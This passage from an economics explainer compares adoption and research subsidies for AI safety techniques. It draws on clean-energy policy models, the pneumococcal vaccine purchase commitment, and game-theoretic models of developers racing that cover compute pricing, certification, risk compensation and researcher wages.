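Here Q is total renewable output to date, H is the stock of knowledge from research, and Q₁ and H₁ are their starting values. Doubling either Q or H lowers costs by about 10%. Fischer and Newell assume that firms capture only half the benefit of what they learn and the rest spills over to others.

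They first imposed a price of $7 per ton of carbon dioxide, which reduced emissions by 4.8%. They then adjusted each of the other policies until it achieved the same total reduction, and compared the costs to the economy. If the cost of the emissions price is 1, the others are:

- a limit on average emissions per unit of electricity, with tradable permits: 1.41
- a tax on fossil power: 1.61
- a required share of renewable power: 2.04
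- a subsidy for renewable power: 2.47
- a subsidy for renewables research: 12.49

The last two correspond to an adoption subsidy and a research subsidy. On this measure, the research subsidy costs five times as much as the adoption subsidy.

| | Subsidy for renewable power | Subsidy for renewables research |
|---|---|---|
| Rate needed | 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour | 88% of research costs |
| Change in emissions, first stage | −2.9% | −0.4% |
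| Change in emissions, second stage | −5.3% | −5.9% |
| Increase in renewable power, first stage | 86% | 11% |
| Increase in renewable power, second stage | 109% | 122% |
| Increase in renewables research | 277% | 4,043% |
| Additional fall in renewables cost | 11% | 25% |
| Net cost to the government, per year | $4.8 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Net cost to the economy, per year | $0.58 billion | $2.9 billion |

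The research subsidy does so badly because it achieves almost nothing in the first stage, so nearly all of the reduction has to come in the second, when renewable power must compete with fossil fuels without further help. That requires a much larger fall in costs. Each additional fall takes more research than the one before, so research has to grow to more than forty times its usual level.

The two subsidies are much closer in government spending, with the research subsidy taking only about 15% more public money than the subsidy for renewable power. Much of the renewable subsidy is a transfer to consumers through cheaper electricity, while the research subsidy pays for real work. For a funder with a fixed budget, the ranking therefore doesn't mean that a dollar for adoption achieves five times as much as a dollar for research.

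Research seems to do better when budgets are small. Fischer and Newell also calculated the subsidies that would just offset knowledge spillovers. The research subsidy was 50% of research costs, or about 6% of the revenue from renewable power, and on its own it reduced emissions by 1.4%. The subsidy for learning by doing was 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 4% of the electricity price, and on its own it reduced emissions by 0.3%. By this rough comparison, the same amount of public money reduced emissions about three times as much when spent on research. The earliest research money goes to the easiest improvements, so the advantage disappears as the budget grows.

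This also explains why Fischer and Newell favour a mix. With both modest subsidies in place, an emissions price of $4.50 achieves the same reduction as a price of $7 alone. The economy gains about $40 million a year, before counting any environmental benefit, instead of losing $240 million. The research subsidy produces most of the gain, while the price still produces most of the emissions reduction. The 50% rate follows the same logic as the 90% subsidy in the ten-developer example.

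### How far the ranking depends on assumptions

Fischer and Newell ran the model again under eleven other sets of assumptions. The research subsidy remained the most expensive policy every time, but its margin varied enormously. In these results, the emissions price again costs 1:

| Assumption | Subsidy for renewable power | Subsidy for renewables research |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 2.47 | 12.49 |
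| Firms capture only a quarter of the benefit of their knowledge | 2.34 | 3.49 |
| Costs fall only through research | 2.78 | 4.27 |
| Research is more productive | 1.73 | 4.52 |
| Research is less productive | 3.09 | 44.46 |
| The second stage lasts 80 years | 2.12 | 7.95 |

Some of these alternatives may fit AI safety better than the central case. Ideas and algorithms are easy to copy, so firms may capture less than half of the benefit. Research may also be more productive. Doubling the stock of research knowledge cuts costs by 10% in the central case and by 13% in the more productive case. That small change lowers the cost of the research subsidy from 12.49 to 4.52. Anthropic's researchers reduced the computing needed for their filters by about 96% in roughly a year. This makes the central case look pessimistic for filters, but one success is poor evidence about research in general, especially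 one that Anthropic chose to publish.

For methods against deception in advanced systems, the less productive case might be a closer fit, or the model might not apply. Fischer and Newell studied gradual improvements to technologies that already worked, and a modest reduction in emissions. They say research may matter more where the goal requires a breakthrough, a case their model does not cover. Paying for each use of a technique has no direct effect until the technique exists.

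Another assumption probably makes research look better than it would be for AI. Fischer and Newell assume that renewables improve but fossil power technology does not. In AI the cheap technique keeps improving too, so the gap narrows only if a funded discovery lowers the safe technique's cost by more than the cheap one's cost falls. But some gaps shrink without either subsidy. If computing became half as expensive, and computing were the whole cost of both techniques in the example, their costs would fall to $0.65 and $0.50, halving the gap to 15 cents.

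### New and mature technologies

*Environmental and Technology Policy Options in the Electricity Sector* (Fischer, Newell and Preonas, 2014) uses a later version of the model, with newer data and a higher target of a 40% reduction in emissions. It treats solar power, which was still immature, separately from wind and other established renewables.

The best combination again paid half the cost of research. It paid 4.9 cents per kilowatt-hour for early solar power but only 0.7 cents for early wind power, because solar still had more to gain from experience. Adding these subsidies to a carbon price lowered the cost of meeting the target by 16%. At least 80% of the gain from correcting knowledge spillovers came from the research subsidy, although Fischer and colleagues assumed that firms capture the same share of the benefit from research as from experience. The research subsidy contributed more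 because additional research is relatively cheap, while getting producers to build much more in the early years is expensive.

Fischer and colleagues reversed this result when they assumed that experience lowers costs faster, that other firms get 80% of the benefit from it, and that the cost of extra research rises more steeply. The subsidy for learning then provided about three quarters of the gain. They think their main assumptions are more likely to overstate than understate the effect of experience, because few studies separate it from the effect of research. Nobody has separated the two effects for AI safety techniques.

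The exact rates are not very reliable. In a draft of the same paper, Fischer, Newell and Preonas (2013) put the best early subsidy for solar power at 0.6 cents, about an eighth of the later figure. The draft used a 20% target and older data. Both versions put the best research subsidy at 50%, but that rate comes directly from the assumption that half of the benefit spills over.

Used alone, a subsidy for renewable power cost three times as much as the carbon price in the 2014 paper and five times as much in the draft. Neither version tested a research subsidy alone. The 2014 paper did include a package with no carbon price, which is closer to the situation in AI, where developers mostly pay nothing for the risk they create. The package combined the research subsidy with a required share of renewable power and a target for energy efficiency, and it cost 68% more than the carbon price alone.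 Two subsidies without a required share would probably do worse, because the requirement also puts an implicit charge on other kinds of power.

### Research support without a reason to adopt

David Popp, an economist at Syracuse University, tested research subsidies in a model of the world economy. His *R&D Subsidies and Climate Policy* (2006) covers growth, emissions and temperature over 350 years. In the model, companies can do research to use energy more efficiently or to lower the cost of a carbon-free energy source. They do too little of this research because of knowledge spillovers.

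Popp compares policies by the increase in total consumption over the period, in 1990 dollars:

| Policy | Gain | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Best carbon tax and research subsidies | $2.43 trillion | 100% |
| Best carbon tax alone | $2.31 trillion | 95% |
| Research subsidies that also take account of climate damage | $0.27 trillion | 11% |
| Research subsidies that correct only for spillovers | $0.23 trillion | 9% |

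By 2105, subsidies correcting for spillovers alone had raised research on carbon-free energy by 50%. But the share of energy from carbon-free sources barely changed, whereas the carbon tax raised it by about five percentage points. Popp's main explanation is that the subsidies help companies invent technologies but give nobody a further reason to adopt them. He also points out that scientists who move into energy research leave other valuable work undone.

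In the model, carbon-free energy initially costs $1,200 per ton of fossil-fuel carbon it replaces. When Popp lowered that starting price to $400, the best subsidy for research on carbon-free energy became much larger, because the research could make it competitive sooner. This matches the earlier example of a 60-cent gap, in which only the second cut raised adoption.

Popp's results are limited evidence for adoption subsidies because he compares research subsidies with a carbon tax, which makes every user of fossil fuel pay for the damage, and not with a payment for using carbon-free energy. His results do suggest that a funder of research should ask what will make developers use the result. The answer may be simple for a filter that will cost almost nothing, but research alone would not get developers to use a technique that still costs 45 cents more per task than the alternative.

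### What happened with wind and solar power

Governments have spent far more on deployment relative to research than these models recommend. Zachmann, Serwaah and Peruzzi (2014), in *When and How to Support Renewables?*, estimate that six European countries spent about €48 billion on deploying wind and solar power in 2010, after subtracting the value of the electricity, and €315 million on research, development and demonstration, a ratio of about 150 to 1. In the main scenario of Fischer and colleagues, the best ratio is below 1 for wind and only slightly above 1 for solar. It reaches 10 to 1 for solar in the scenario most favourable to learning by doing.

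Zachmann and colleagues studied which policies coincided with innovation in 28 countries from 1990 to 2010. Support for research and support for deployment each coincided with more patents and with more competitive wind and solar industries, and the two together had a stronger association than either alone. Research support was more closely linked to patents, and deployment support to competitiveness. Wind patenting was highest where current deployment followed earlier spending on research. More deployment in one country also coincided with more patents in nearby countries, which suggests that some knowledge crossed borders.

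These are correlations, and cause may run in the other direction. People install more of a technology when it gets cheaper for any reason, so deployment rises as costs fall even if it does nothing to lower them. Zachmann and colleagues cite a review of 35 studies of learning in wind power, which found most of the estimates statistically unreliable. The earlier studies they discuss also reached different conclusions about which kind of spending works better. One found that research spending worked better for wind and price incentives for solar. Another found that most energy technologies responded more to market growth than to public research, though wind responded about equally to both.

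Even if deployment explained most of the fall in costs, research could still be the better use of the next euro. If the €48 billion spent on deployment lowered costs four times as much as the €315 million spent on research, research would still have achieved nearly forty times as much per euro. Zachmann and colleagues worry that the balance is wrong, but they do not estimate the effect of moving money from one to the other.

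*Demanding Innovation* (2023), by the Cornell economist Todd Gerarden, comes closer to measuring cause and effect for solar panels. Gerarden estimated a model of competition between manufacturers and used it to simulate the market without subsidies for buyers. He found that the subsidies raised worldwide adoption by about half between 2010 and 2015, before counting their effect on innovation. They also gave manufacturers a reason to improve their technology, and counting those improvements raised the estimated benefits to outsiders by at least a fifth. Because manufacturers sell worldwide, a subsidy in one country led to more adoption in others.

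Gerarden's result supports the claim that adoption subsidies can lead private firms to innovate. It also suggests that, over those years, much of the benefit came directly from the extra panels. His estimates depend on how well the model describes what manufacturers would have done without the subsidies, and he does not compare the subsidies with an equal amount of research funding.

### A promise to buy vaccines

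An advance market commitment is an adoption subsidy that a funder promises before the product is ready. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation began one for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of death among young children in poor countries. They committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of the first doses. In return, manufacturers agreed to supply further doses for years for no more than $3.50 each.

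Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) report in *Advance Market Commitments* that three vaccines were developed and that immunising more than 150 million children with them saved an estimated 700,000 lives. They also found that coverage in poor countries grew faster than coverage of rotavirus vaccines, which had no such commitment. The comparison is useful but imperfect because the two kinds of vaccine differed in other ways, including how easily manufacturers could expand production.

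The programme offers weaker evidence that a promised market leads to new discoveries. Companies were already in the late stages of developing suitable vaccines when it began, so the money mainly encouraged them to build factories and supply poor countries. This is more like paying for wider use of an AI filter that already works than rewarding a solution to deceptive alignment.

The price cap is the part most worth copying. In the AI example, a funder could promise 10 cents per task for the first 50 million safe tasks if the supplier agrees to sell the technique at a set low price afterwards. The funder would spend at most $5 million, and the supplier couldn't absorb the subsidy by raising its price later. Xu and colleagues' model implies that the contract would also need to cover how easily customers can adapt the technique. Certification would be harder than it was for vaccines, which regulators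 already knew how to test.

### Can safety follow clean energy's path?

The optimistic argument for adoption subsidies draws on solar power. Governments paid people to use it while it was expensive, production grew, costs fell, and it could eventually compete with much less help. If safe AI techniques followed the same path, a temporary adoption subsidy could permanently close the gap.

The first objection is that nobody knows how much of solar's progress the subsidies caused. Gerarden's work is evidence that they helped, but research had begun long before the large deployment programmes. Zachmann and colleagues trace substantial public programmes on solar cells and wind turbines to the oil crises of the 1970s. A funder that copied only the deployment subsidies would leave out the research that gave companies something to deploy.

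Solar panels are also unusually well suited to this kind of policy. Solar electricity can run the same appliances as electricity from coal, so buyers mostly need to compare price and timing. A safer AI system may give worse answers, which some customers would reject at any price. Manufacturers can also make the same panel millions of times and improve the process as they go. Filters and monitors are the AI techniques most like panels in this respect, but filter developers, unlike panel makers, face attackers who adapt to their product.

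The fall in the cost of Anthropic's filters is the best AI parallel to the fall in the cost of solar power, but it happened without an adoption subsidy. Anthropic was already paying for the computing the filters used, so it had its own reason to make them cheaper. A funder's money would probably do more for techniques that developers rarely use, because nobody spends enough on those to justify research into cutting their cost.

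## How competition between developers changes the answer

In the invented example, developers' willingness to pay for the safe technique ranges from $0 to $0.40 a task. Rivalry can lower it, because a developer that raises its price to cover the cost gap loses customers to competitors that keep the cheap technique. Suppose the threat of lost sales halves every developer's willingness to pay, so that it is spread evenly from $0 to $0.20. As long as g − s lies between those two figures,

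share of tasks using the safe technique = (0.20 − (g − s)) / 0.20

| Policy | Net cost gap | Safe use, original example | Safe use with rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.30 | 25% | 0% |
| 10-cent adoption subsidy | $0.20 | 50% | 0% |
| Research that cuts the gap by 10 cents | $0.20 | 50% | 0% |
| Both | $0.10 | 75% | 50% |

A funder that tried each subsidy separately would conclude that neither works. Together they bring safe use to 50%, and the adoption subsidy costs $5 million a year. Reaching 50% without the research would cost 20 cents on each of those 50 million tasks, or $10 million a year. So research that doesn't increase safe use by itself can still save the funder $5 million a year.

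Rivalry doesn't make every dollar less effective. Nobody in this version uses the safe technique without help, so no money goes to tasks that were already safe. If the funder spent its $5 million on a subsidy of about 16 cents instead of 10, it would get about 31 million additional safe tasks without any research, compared with 25 million in the original example. The danger is in setting the rate too low. (The 31 million also depends on the assumption that rivalry halves everyone's willingness to pay. If it left most developers unwilling to pay anything, the funder would have to cover nearly the whole 30 cents.)

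A developer's willingness to pay for a safety technique also depends on what its competitors do. If a subsidy gets several developers to adopt the technique at once, each loses fewer customers by adopting it, so their willingness to pay recovers somewhat. This is a reason to offer the subsidy to all competitors, at a rate high enough to persuade more than one to adopt.

Nobody seems to have measured how much competition lowers developers' willingness to pay for AI safety. Economists have built formal models of competition between AI developers, but competition is bad for safety in only some of them.

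### A race for one prize

The safety equation of Jensen and colleagues belongs to a model in which developers race to build a new AI system. Each developer buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s):

performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

B and β describe how productively compute raises performance, as A and α do for safety. Safety is measured as odds, so s = 9 means the developer has a 90% chance of not causing a disaster. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. If it performs twice as well as its only rival, it wins two times in three.

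In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. A disaster cancels the prize and costs each developer an amount d. If the prize is worth 1, then

expected payoff = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p)

where σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster and q is the developer's chance of winning. If two equal developers both double their performance, each still wins half the time. But if θ is positive, both have become less safe, or have to spend more on safety to stay where they were.

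Jensen and colleagues use this model to ask what happens when compute gets cheaper. If a developer doubles its compute for both purposes, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, safety rises by 19% if θ is 0.5 and falls by 16% if θ is 1.5. The same comparison decides the outcome of the race. Among identical developers, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if and only if

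θ > α/β

A general subsidy for compute therefore reduces safety when better performance makes a system much harder to keep safe. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that safety scores and performance both improve predictably with scale, but this evidence does not give a value for θ. Their results are patterns they found by solving the model for many combinations of values, not mathematical proofs.

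### Subsidising one competitor

A funder could instead support a single developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as the funder wants. The rivals can no longer compete, so the subsidised developer can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap compute on safety. This works only if the developer values performance solely as a way to win. A developer that wanted the most powerful system for its own sake would keep spending on performance after its rivals had given up.

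A smaller subsidy could make a disaster more likely by turning a tie between developers into a slight lead, even if the subsidised developer behaved well. According to *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the model for general readers, safety can be especially poor when one developer has only a slight lead, because the others may skimp on it to catch up.

If the developers differ in ability, the choice of which one to subsidise depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues compared a leader with a laggard whose compute was half as productive, and let one of them buy compute at half price. When θ was low, both were willing to invest in safety, and helping the laggard was better because helping the leader would have widened the gap and pushed the laggard to invest less in safety. At higher values of θ, helping the leader was better because it relieved the pressure on the developer most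 likely to win. When θ was very high, it was best to subsidise neither.

Jensen and colleagues found that supporting the developer that cares most about safety works reliably only under narrow conditions. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer believes that safety is almost effortless, the funder should help its more worried rival. When the difference in beliefs is smaller, helping the less worried developer can be better. If losers can cause disasters too, even a large difference in beliefs does not determine which developer the funder should help.

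When the developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, a post in a series on the same model, mostly found it safer to charge the more cautious developer a higher price for compute than its rival. This is because a cautious developer that falls behind gives up much less safety to catch up than a reckless one does. The result held in the post's examples even when the cautious developer was also better at producing safety. In one exception, the cautious developer was better at producing performance, and giving it the lower price was safer for a middle range of θ.

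The post suggests that much of this comes from assuming that losing developers can also cause disasters. In an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, only the best-performing system can cause one, and a developer that cannot win drops out. In that model, a subsidy that gave the cautious developer a decisive lead would remove its reckless rival from the race instead of making it more desperate. It is hard to know in advance whether a real laggard would give up, so a funder has little basis for choosing which developer to subsidise.

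These results concern cheap compute for any purpose, but they also matter for subsidies for safe techniques. A research grant to a developer that keeps the results to itself changes who is ahead much more than published research does, provided that all developers can use what is published. A flat adoption subsidy open to every developer can still favour the largest, which spreads the fixed costs of a safe technique over more tasks.

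### Conditions on the money

Jensen also summarises *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a follow-up paper written with Trager and Emery-Xu. It compares four policies: a compute subsidy for any use, a subsidy for safety research only, a subsidy for developers that an auditor certifies as safe enough, and a penalty for those that fall short. Restricting the subsidy to safety research works better than letting developers choose how to use it. Certification and penalties can work much better still, on both safety and cost.

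The summary gives no figures, but the equations of the original model show how large the differences can be. Take two identical developers with A = 10, B = 1, α = β = 0.5, θ = 1 and d = 1, which means that a disaster costs each developer as much as the prize is worth. These values are invented. Without any policy, each developer has an 8.7% chance of causing a disaster. Suppose the auditor certifies developers whose chance is at most 6%, and that the subsidy for certified developers is a flat payment. Solving the equations gives:

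| Policy | Chance of a disaster | Cost to the funder, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 0 |
| Half-price compute for any use | 16.7% | 20.8% |
| Half-price compute for safety only | 14.2% | 9.5% |
| Payment to each certified developer | 11.6% | 3.2% |
| Fine for each uncertified developer | 11.6% | 0 |

Halving the price of all compute doesn't change safety here because θ equals α/β. Developers buy twice as much compute for both safety and performance, and the effects on safety cancel out. When only the compute for safety is cheaper, developers use more of it, but they also use about a fifth more compute for performance.

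The certification payment costs so little because it only has to outweigh the advantage of being slightly less safe than a rival, which in this example is worth at most 1.6% of the prize. A payment or fine just above that makes certification the better choice for each developer, whatever the other does. With a fine, the funder pays only for the audits, because nobody incurs the fine.

According to the follow-up, developers might welcome penalties because each would prefer a safer race but fears that the other will cheat. A penalty removes that fear. In the example, the fine raises each developer's expected payoff from 15% to 21% of the prize. A fine too small to change anyone's behaviour would only cost developers money.

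An adoption subsidy for one technique is closest to the subsidy for safety only, since it lowers the price of one way of being safe and leaves everything else to the developer. To get the advantages of certification, the funder would have to pay for low overall risk instead, and judge that risk after the subsidy has taken effect. By then, a developer that looked careful when it applied might have used the money to compete harder, and rivals that were left out might have become more reckless.

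All of this assumes that an auditor can tell a 6% chance of disaster from an 8.7% one. No existing test of an AI system is nearly that precise. The ranking is still useful where an auditor can check a reasonable substitute, such as whether a system resists a defined set of attacks. But the near-zero cost estimate for the last two policies is too optimistic.

### Competition for customers

Competition looks more favourable in Tsoy's model, which has one language-model provider and competing client firms but leaves out catastrophic risk. Accidents cost the clients money, and both the provider and the clients can reduce them by paying for more safety training data.

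The provider moves first and trains on n examples. Because these are less relevant to a client's work than its own data, they are worth only n^ρ examples to the client, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. The client then adds k examples of its own:

k = max(0, K − n^ρ), where K = (βbv / λ)^(1/(1+β))

K is the total amount of useful data the client wants. It rises with b, the losses from imperfect training, and with v, the profit the client loses when its costs rise. It falls with λ, the client's cost per example. As before, β describes how easily the model learns from safety data.

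Competition raises K because each client counts business taken from the others as a gain, although the industry gains nothing when a customer switches firms. With five clients, a β of 1 and moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), each client aims for 53% more useful data than would maximise the industry's joint profit. With two clients, the excess is 15%.

More competitors don't necessarily lead to more safety. Each of the five clients has a smaller market share than either of the two, so it has less to gain from lower costs, and its K is about 17% lower. The excess grows only because the amount that would maximise joint profit falls even faster. The excess also isn't necessarily wasteful. If we include customers' gains from lower prices, the five clients aim for about 3% too little data, even before we count any harm that accidents do to customers.

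If the provider has m clients, recovers a share z of their gains through its fees and pays λ_p per example, the amount it chooses is the smaller of

n₁ = (m z ρ λ / λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

n₂ = (m z ρ β b v / λ_p)^(1/(1+ρβ))

but never less than 1. While clients still collect data themselves, n₁ applies, and the provider's work mainly saves them that expense. Once the provider does so much that clients collect nothing, n₂ applies, and more of its data means fewer accidents. This is more likely with many clients, because the provider does the work once and charges each of them for it.

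If ρ is 0.5 and the provider recovers half of its clients' gains, n₁ is a quarter of what it would be if the provider recovered all of them. A provider that charges by the token recovers less of these gains than one that charges a subscription, because token fees make clients' products more expensive and reduce sales.

The formulas also show that it matters who receives a subsidy, because clients may collect less data when the provider collects more. Suppose each client wants the equivalent of 1,000 useful examples. The provider trains on 250,000, which are worth 500 to each client, and each client adds 500 of its own. If the government pays 17% of the provider's data costs, the provider trains on about 360,000 examples, worth 600 to each client. Each client then collects only 400, so the products are exactly as safe as before.

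If the government instead pays half of the clients' data costs, K rises to about 1,414. The provider cuts back sharply, to 62,500 examples worth 250, because saving its clients money on data is now less valuable. The clients more than make up for this by collecting about 1,164 examples each, and the losses from imperfect training fall by 29%. So as long as clients do some safety training of their own, only a subsidy to them increases safety.

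If clients have stopped collecting data, a small subsidy to them achieves nothing, and the money should go to the provider. Paying half of the provider's costs would then increase its data by 59% and the value of that data to clients by 26%. Subsidising the provider can also be worthwhile while clients still collect data, because it is often cheaper for the provider to do the work once than for every client to repeat it. In that case the subsidy lowers costs rather than preventing accidents. Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of the money by taxing the firms that benefit.

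This matters for research subsidies because the provider's safety training, like published research, benefits many firms. If those firms respond by spending less on safety, public money for shared safety work may replace private money without reducing accidents. A funder should therefore check whether the firms it wants to help already pay for similar work.

### Why more developers can mean more risk

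*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a paper from the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt University, supports the opposite conclusion. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people). Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger part of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

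Above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing to AGI even though each expects to lose more than it gains. Suppose, for example, that two equally matched firms can race, winning is worth 1, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 10, whichever firm wins. If both race, each has a 40% chance of winning without a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.4 − 2 = −1.6. A firm that stays out while its rival races has an expected payoff of −2, because the catastrophe would hit it anyway. If each firm expects the other to race, both race, although both would be better off if neither did.

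*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model but describes much the same trap, which it calls the "suicide region". It argues that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment in advance, even when the risk is existential. In the invented case, each racing firm has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe itself. A firm would stay out of the race if causing a catastrophe cost it a further 4 or more, but only if it expected to be able to pay. A company that would be bankrupt or gone after a catastrophe has little reason to fear liability for it.

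Much of the disagreement with Tsoy comes from these assumptions:

| | Tsoy | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What firms compete for | Customers, whom they share | Being first |
| Who loses from an accident | The client whose product failed | Every firm |
| What a firm gives up for safety | Money for training data | Speed |
| Effect of being safer than a rival | Lower costs and more sales | A lower chance of being first |

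Although the two models reach different conclusions, in both of them a firm has less reason to spend on safety when it has more competitors. In Tsoy's model, firms can spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. When enough of them sell similar enough products, they also spend more than is best for firms and customers together. But neither standard directly includes the harm that accidents do to customers. Tsoy's model is the better guide to faults that embarrass a business in front of its customers, and the Chicago model is the better guide to dangers that would fall on everyone. A company can face both kinds of risk at once. It might work hard to stop its chatbot from insulting people while neglecting the risk that its next system helps someone build a weapon.

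The number of competitors also affects whether giving developers more money helps. In the Chicago model, more resources per firm always bring AGI closer. When there are few firms, more resources can also reduce the risk, because each firm can invest in safety as well as speed, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the university's school of public policy. Above the critical number of firms, more resources increase the risk.

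Neither kind of subsidy avoids this problem. In the original example without rivalry, the 10-cent adoption subsidy and the 10-cent research saving each leave the industry and its customers $3.75 million a year better off, before counting any harm prevented. Developers can use whatever they keep of that money to build more powerful systems faster, though they have less to spend on the race if competition forces them to pass it on as lower prices.

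Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues discuss other policies that change the race itself, including mergers and credible promises to go slowly. A government could also enter the race with a cautious project, which in their model can lead private competitors to be more careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models scenarios with three leading companies, in which removing the contest closes most of the gap between the outcomes of racing and full coordination. Its inputs are illustrative, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the result is a reason to look at what winners gain, but it doesn't establish how much those gains matter.

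### Risk compensation

People who feel safer sometimes take more risks, which is called risk compensation. A cyclist might ride faster with a helmet. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* applies the idea to AI. In its hypothetical example, safety researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, yet the systems that companies deploy a few years later are as dangerous as before. In the underlying model, by Trager and colleagues, the discovery lets a company build a more powerful system at the same level of risk. Competition pushes companies to do so, which can cancel the whole benefit.

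Risk compensation usually offsets only part of the benefit of research. In the earlier example with two identical developers, suppose research doubles A, so the same compute produces twice as much safety at any level of performance. If the developers didn't change their behaviour, the chance of a disaster would fall from 16.7% to 8.9%. But each developer now has less to gain from adding more safety, so they use 40% more compute for performance and cut the share of compute that goes to safety from 52% to 37%. As a result, the chance of a disaster falls only to 11.9%, and nearly two fifths of the benefit is lost.

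The incentive to raise performance matters less when developers are already building the most powerful system they can. If the two developers could not raise performance, the chance of a disaster would fall to 10.7%, and the remaining shortfall would come from lower safety spending. Modeling Cooperation concludes that small safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies have already pushed performance to its limit. More careful companies have limited their systems' performance, and a small safety improvement may persuade them to raise it.

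Cheaper safety can even increase total risk in this model, though Modeling Cooperation thinks that is very unlikely in practice. It happens only if the improvement works equally well at every level of performance and a particular rule decides who wins. A more realistic worry is that safety research will also improve capabilities, which would raise the limit on performance.

Risk compensation weakens both subsidies. A developer that receives a subsidised filter may respond by releasing a more powerful model or cutting back on testing. Suppose a safety technique halves the expected harm from each task, and the developer responds by using a model that is 40% more dangerous. Harm then falls to 0.5 × 1.4 = 70% of its original level, a reduction of 30% instead of 50%. The funder gets three fifths of the benefit for the same money, whether it subsidised adoption or research.

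One advantage of an adoption subsidy here is that the funder can attach conditions to each payment. It could refuse to pay for a filter on a model that fails other safety tests, or require the developer to keep its testing budget at last year's level. Once research is public, any developer can use it without promising anything in return. A funder of research could share the results only with developers that accept conditions, but that would slow the spread of a technique it wants everyone to adopt.

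Research still makes such conditions cheaper to meet. In the two-developer example, doubling A lowers each developer's chance of causing a disaster to 6.1% without any payment. A funder that required 6% would then need to pay each developer only a tiny amount, instead of 1.6% of the prize. Or it could spend the money it had planned to and demand a stricter standard.

Faster safety research may not end a race between developers by itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each race, slow down or pause while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of that knowledge. Even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can develop their technology, both firms racing at full speed can remain a stable outcome. Each firm races because it expects the other to, so a funder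 would also have to give each a reason to expect the other to hold back.

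## How prices, wages and research elsewhere respond

The comparisons so far treat researchers' pay, the price of computing power and the yearly number of tasks as fixed. That is reasonable for a small grant or a trial payment, but a programme large enough to change the whole industry's behaviour would change all three and draw researchers away from other work. Calculations for a single technique omit these general equilibrium effects, which affect the two subsidies unequally.

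### Scarce researchers

Research money buys less research if much of it goes into higher pay. Suppose a government covers a share s of the cost of safety research. Let a and b be the percentage responses of supply and demand to a 1% change in price, as in the pass-through formula, but with researchers as the suppliers and their employers as the buyers. If pay rises by x, the cost to employers falls by s − x, so they want b(s − x) more research, while researchers supply ax more. For a small subsidy, these two amounts are equal when

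rise in pay = s × b / (a + b)

rise in research = s × ab / (a + b)

With a 10% subsidy and b equal to 1, the results are:

| Supply elasticity (a) | Rise in pay | Rise in research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 2% | 8% |

A grant for a single project can have the same effect without its funder noticing. Suppose that employers spend $80 million a year on safety researchers, that a is 0.2, and that a foundation adds $8 million. Pay rises by about 8%. The foundation can still hire researchers who would have cost $7.4 million before, so its project looks well staffed. But the other employers' $80 million now buys only what $73.9 million did before. The field gains about $1.3 million worth of research, or 16 cents for each dollar of the grant.

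The best-known evidence for this effect comes from American government research, much of it for defence. Goolsbee (1998) points out in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that most research spending goes on salaries and that the supply of scientists responds little to pay. Using survey data on wages, he found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, above all for physicists and aeronautical engineers. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. Firms without public funding also have to pay the higher wages, so they do less research.

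An error of that size would matter in the earlier comparison at equal spending, where research that added 75 million safe tasks broke even with the adoption subsidy at a cost of $15 million. If the 75 million were 30 to 50% too high, the research would add only 50 to 58 million tasks and would break even at $10 million to $11.5 million.

Safety research may be less affected by this than physics was, because people can enter it from nearby fields. The UK's Alignment Project received many more applications than it funded, and it funds work well beyond computer science. This suggests that the supply of people who want to do safety research is fairly elastic. It is weaker evidence that the supply of people who can do it well is elastic, and applying for a grant is much easier than changing careers. Supply also responds less in the first year than in the fifth, because new researchers need training.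 Automated researchers could reduce the need for people, but they would require computing power.

Higher pay for scientists weakens the research subsidy most, but it also weakens the adoption subsidy somewhat. Companies that respond to the larger market an adoption subsidy creates by looking for cheaper methods have to hire from the same pool of scientists. Higher pay doesn't reduce the adoption subsidy's direct effect, since a developer can turn on an existing filter without hiring a scientist.

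### Scarce computing power

A shortage of computing power does more damage to an adoption subsidy. The safe technique often uses more computing power than the cheap one, so paying developers to use it raises demand for computing power and therefore its price. The higher price widens the cost gap that the subsidy is meant to cover.

Suppose that, in the invented example, computing is the whole cost of both techniques, the 100 million tasks use all the computing available, and suppliers provide 1% more when its price rises by 1%. The 10-cent adoption subsidy then raises the price of computing by almost 6%, and safe use reaches 46% instead of 50%. If research instead cuts the computing needed for a safe task from $1.30 to $1.20 at the old price, the price rises by only about 2%, and safe use reaches 49%.

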